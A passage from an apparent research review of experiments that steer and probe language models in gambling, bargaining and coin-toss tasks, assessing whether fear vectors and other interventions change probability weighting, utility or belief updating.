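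The model chose between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. In a sharing game, it could accept or reject an offer of part of 100 tokens, and if it rejected the offer, neither player got anything. Across these games and two creative tasks, the feature and probe methods often changed behaviour more than simple prompts did. Their advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

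The chance of winning the lottery was always 50%, so, as with Marks and Vollberg's gambles, the results can't show whether steering changed the model's utility function or the weight it gave to a 50% chance.

### A signal that probes can read but steering can't use

Walsh and Barkett (2026) found in *Representation Without Control* that a readable internal signal had little effect on choices. They studied the realization effect, in which people take more risk after paper losses than after settled ones. Pooled answers from 25 language models changed with how the prompt described earlier gains and losses, but didn't follow the human pattern. For example, settled losses raised later wagers instead of lowering them.

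To look for a signal in Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett then averaged the difference in layer 18 activations over 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled. In new pairs, the settled version scored higher along the direction of this average difference 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the set. But pairs with a larger difference along this direction did not have a larger difference in wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

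Steering was no more successful. The model had to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. Adding the vector at the last token raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the vector's strength. Reversing the vector also raised the average wager, by 12 francs, when it should have lowered it. The median change was zero in every case.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the vector wasn't simply too weak to change the model's wagers, because even a weak vector should have opposite effects when reversed. But a similar vector had only a small effect when the model had to label each scenario as settled or still on paper. It raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and reversing it lowered the share to 12%. If steering hardly changes the model's answer about whether a loss is settled, its failure to change a wager is weak evidence that the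 wager doesn't depend on that information.

They also tested only one layer and one token position. The number direction in Cacioli's experiments had its clearest effect at a layer where the geometry was weaker, so the best layer for a probe may be a poor one for steering. The study still tests sensitivity to the prompt, a readable signal and control over the choice in one model, while other work often treats these as interchangeable. It has no random-vector control, and the signal it tests isn't a probability.

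### Weighting curves under induced fear

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of distorted probability codes. It measures a probability weighting curve in language models before and after inducing fear, either with a prompt telling the model to act like a frightened person or with a vector built using a probe trained on activations for fearful and neutral text. In the main model, Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues added the vector at layers 25 and 26 to every newly generated token, including the written reasoning.

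Each choice was between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with one prize. The chance of winning was between 30% and 70%. The prizes made the gamble's expected value 5% to 15% higher or lower than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues fitted a power utility function and a version of Prelec's weighting function with two parameters:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weighting is linear. Raising β lowers the weight on every probability below 100%. The curve bends towards an inverse-S when α is below 1 and towards an S when α is above 1.

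With written reasoning turned on and no induced fear, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. Its fitted weighting function was close to linear, and its utility exponent was close to 1. When models answered without reasoning, their choices often depended little on expected value.

With the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, and even high chances of winning had low fitted weights. With the fear vector, the model still gambled more when the expected value was higher, but it underweighted small and moderate chances while weighting large ones more accurately. As the vector became stronger, α and β both rose, and the utility exponent fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. At very high strengths, choices became less sensitive to expected value.

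The comparison doesn't include a random vector of the same size. But vectors for other emotions shifted Qwen3-4B's gambling in the same directions that studies have found in people, in whom anger tends to increase risk-taking. Adding a vector therefore doesn't automatically make the model more cautious.

### What the changed curve says about the code

Adding the fear vector changes the fitted w even though the gambles state the same probabilities. This suggests that the added distortion enters after the model has encoded the stated probability. The timing of the intervention also supports this. The vector affected only newly generated tokens, so the activations for "40%" in the prompt should have been identical in both conditions.

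The argument doesn't work for the fear prompt. The gamble comes after the instruction to be afraid, so the instruction can influence how the model encodes "40%".

This argument applies only to the distortion that the fear vector added. The unsteered model had almost no distortion, so the experiment can't show where distortion arises in a model that has an inverse-S curve without steering. Even if the change happens after the prompt, the model could still be using a distorted representation of the probability. It may repeat the probability several times in its reasoning, with the vector present each time. If the vector shifts the activations for "40%" towards those for a lower chance, the model will be using a distorted representation, although the one in the prompt is accurate.

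Asking the model for an estimate that involves no payoffs, as in the proposed stepwise test, would help here. If the model still estimates 80 wins in 200 tries at a 40% chance with the fear vector applied, the internal representation it uses for that estimate is probably intact. Tak and colleagues describe w as the way someone perceives probabilities, but they inferred it only from choices.

The change could also be partly in utility. Because every gamble had a single prize, lowering the utility exponent from 1 to 0.8 has the same effect on prices as raising β from 1 to 1.25. But a change in the exponent can't produce the rise in α, so that rise is better evidence that the model's response to probability changed.

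The table compares agents that could all look fearful. It shows how large the prize would have to be for each agent to value a gamble as much as a sure $20, followed by the range of prizes in the experiment. The parameter values are illustrative.

| Agent | 30% chance | 45% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $67 | $44 | $29 |
| Curved utility (exponent 0.8, linear w) | $90 | $54 | $31 |
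| General reluctance (values every gamble 20% too low) | $83 | $56 | $36 |
| Distorted weighting (α and β of 1.2, linear utility) | $90 | $50 | $28 |
| Prizes in the experiment | $57–$77 | $38–$51 | $24–$33 |

The weighting agent undervalues small chances but values a 70% chance almost correctly, which resembles the result for the fear vector. Both agents need a $90 prize at 30%, but the curved-utility agent needs a larger prize than the weighting agent at 45% and 70%. Testing several probabilities can therefore help distinguish the agents, provided that the prizes include the amounts at which they switch.

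At a 30% chance, none of the three fearful agents would accept any prize on offer. Their choices would show only that they would need a prize above $77 to accept, and the rest of the estimate would come from the assumed formula. The curve below 30% and above 70% would also come from the formula, because the researchers tested no gambles there.

This problem is worse for the fear prompt. The best gambles were worth 15% more than the sure amount, so an agent that undervalued every gamble by more than about 13% would reject them all. An almost complete refusal to gamble therefore can't reveal the shape of w. If an agent undervalues every gamble by 20%, fitting Prelec's formula gives an α of about 0.74 and a β of about 1.24, because the formula requires a certain prize to have a weight of 1. Tak and colleagues also report an α below 1 and a high β for the fear prompt.

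Two of their other results also point to a general reluctance to gamble. In 50:50 gambles between a gain and a loss, the fear prompt mainly raised the gain the model required before it would accept any loss. It had less effect on how much extra gain the model required for each extra dollar of loss.

The other result comes from a published example of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Under the fear prompt, the model had to choose between saving one life for certain and saving either three or five. It correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but still chose to save one because it was supposed to act afraid. Even the worst outcome of the rejected option was better, so no combination of increasing utility and weighting functions can explain the choice.

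The fear vector may have disrupted the task in a different way. In one example, the steered Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and in its reasoning it kept reconsidering whether to name the better option or the worse one. Occasional confusion like this would add noise and make the model's indifference points harder to estimate, especially if they lay outside the tested range.

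Tak and colleagues also applied the vector only during the written reasoning, leaving the final answer unsteered. Behaviour shifted by a broadly similar amount, so much of the effect seems to pass through the reasoning. The vector may therefore change what the model writes about the gamble rather than how it combines probability and payoff internally. A researcher could test this by copying the steered reasoning into a new, unsteered run. If the choices stayed cautious, the text alone would be enough to cause the shift.

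Unlike the other steering experiments, this study estimates both u and w under an intervention. To locate the distortion, the study would also need an identified probability code, gambles with two prizes, a wider range of prizes and a separate estimate of the probability. Repeating the tradeoff method with and without the vector would show directly whether fear had changed utility.

### The evidence behind an estimate

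Asking a steered model for a probability estimate may miss part of what has changed. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. This weight of evidence is unrelated to w(p).

Suppose two observers start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. The first sees 48 heads in 64 tosses and should put the chance of heads at 49/66, or 74%. The second sees 6 heads in 8 tosses and should put it at 70%. If both then see 4 heads in 16 more tosses, the first estimate should fall only to 65%, while the second should fall to 42%, because the first was based on more evidence.

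Li and colleagues gave nine open models either a list of coin tosses or the number of heads and tails, then added the same new tosses. An ideal observer would treat a list and its totals the same way. But the models gave a list of 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and gave the totals as much weight as 9 to 151. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the 64 tosses had as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones in either format.

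They also tried to create a belief by steering with a vector, the average difference between activations for lists with 75% heads and lists with 25% heads. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering could produce the same prediction as a real list, but sixteen new tosses undid the effect. A neutral passage about a library did not undo it, so the effect hadn't simply faded as the text got longer. The effect persisted in a model with a different attention design.

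For a gamble learned from experience, a patch could therefore make a model price a 20% chance correctly without giving it an estimate that updates with new outcomes as a real 20% estimate would. Checking the price again after several more outcomes would reveal the difference.

The experiments also give reason for caution about using one task to test a code found in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads as the next token tracked a list of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Li and colleagues asked the three smallest models how many heads to expect in 100 more tosses, the slopes were only 0.02 to 0.32. A patch could therefore change a model's prediction of the next outcome but barely change its stated estimate.
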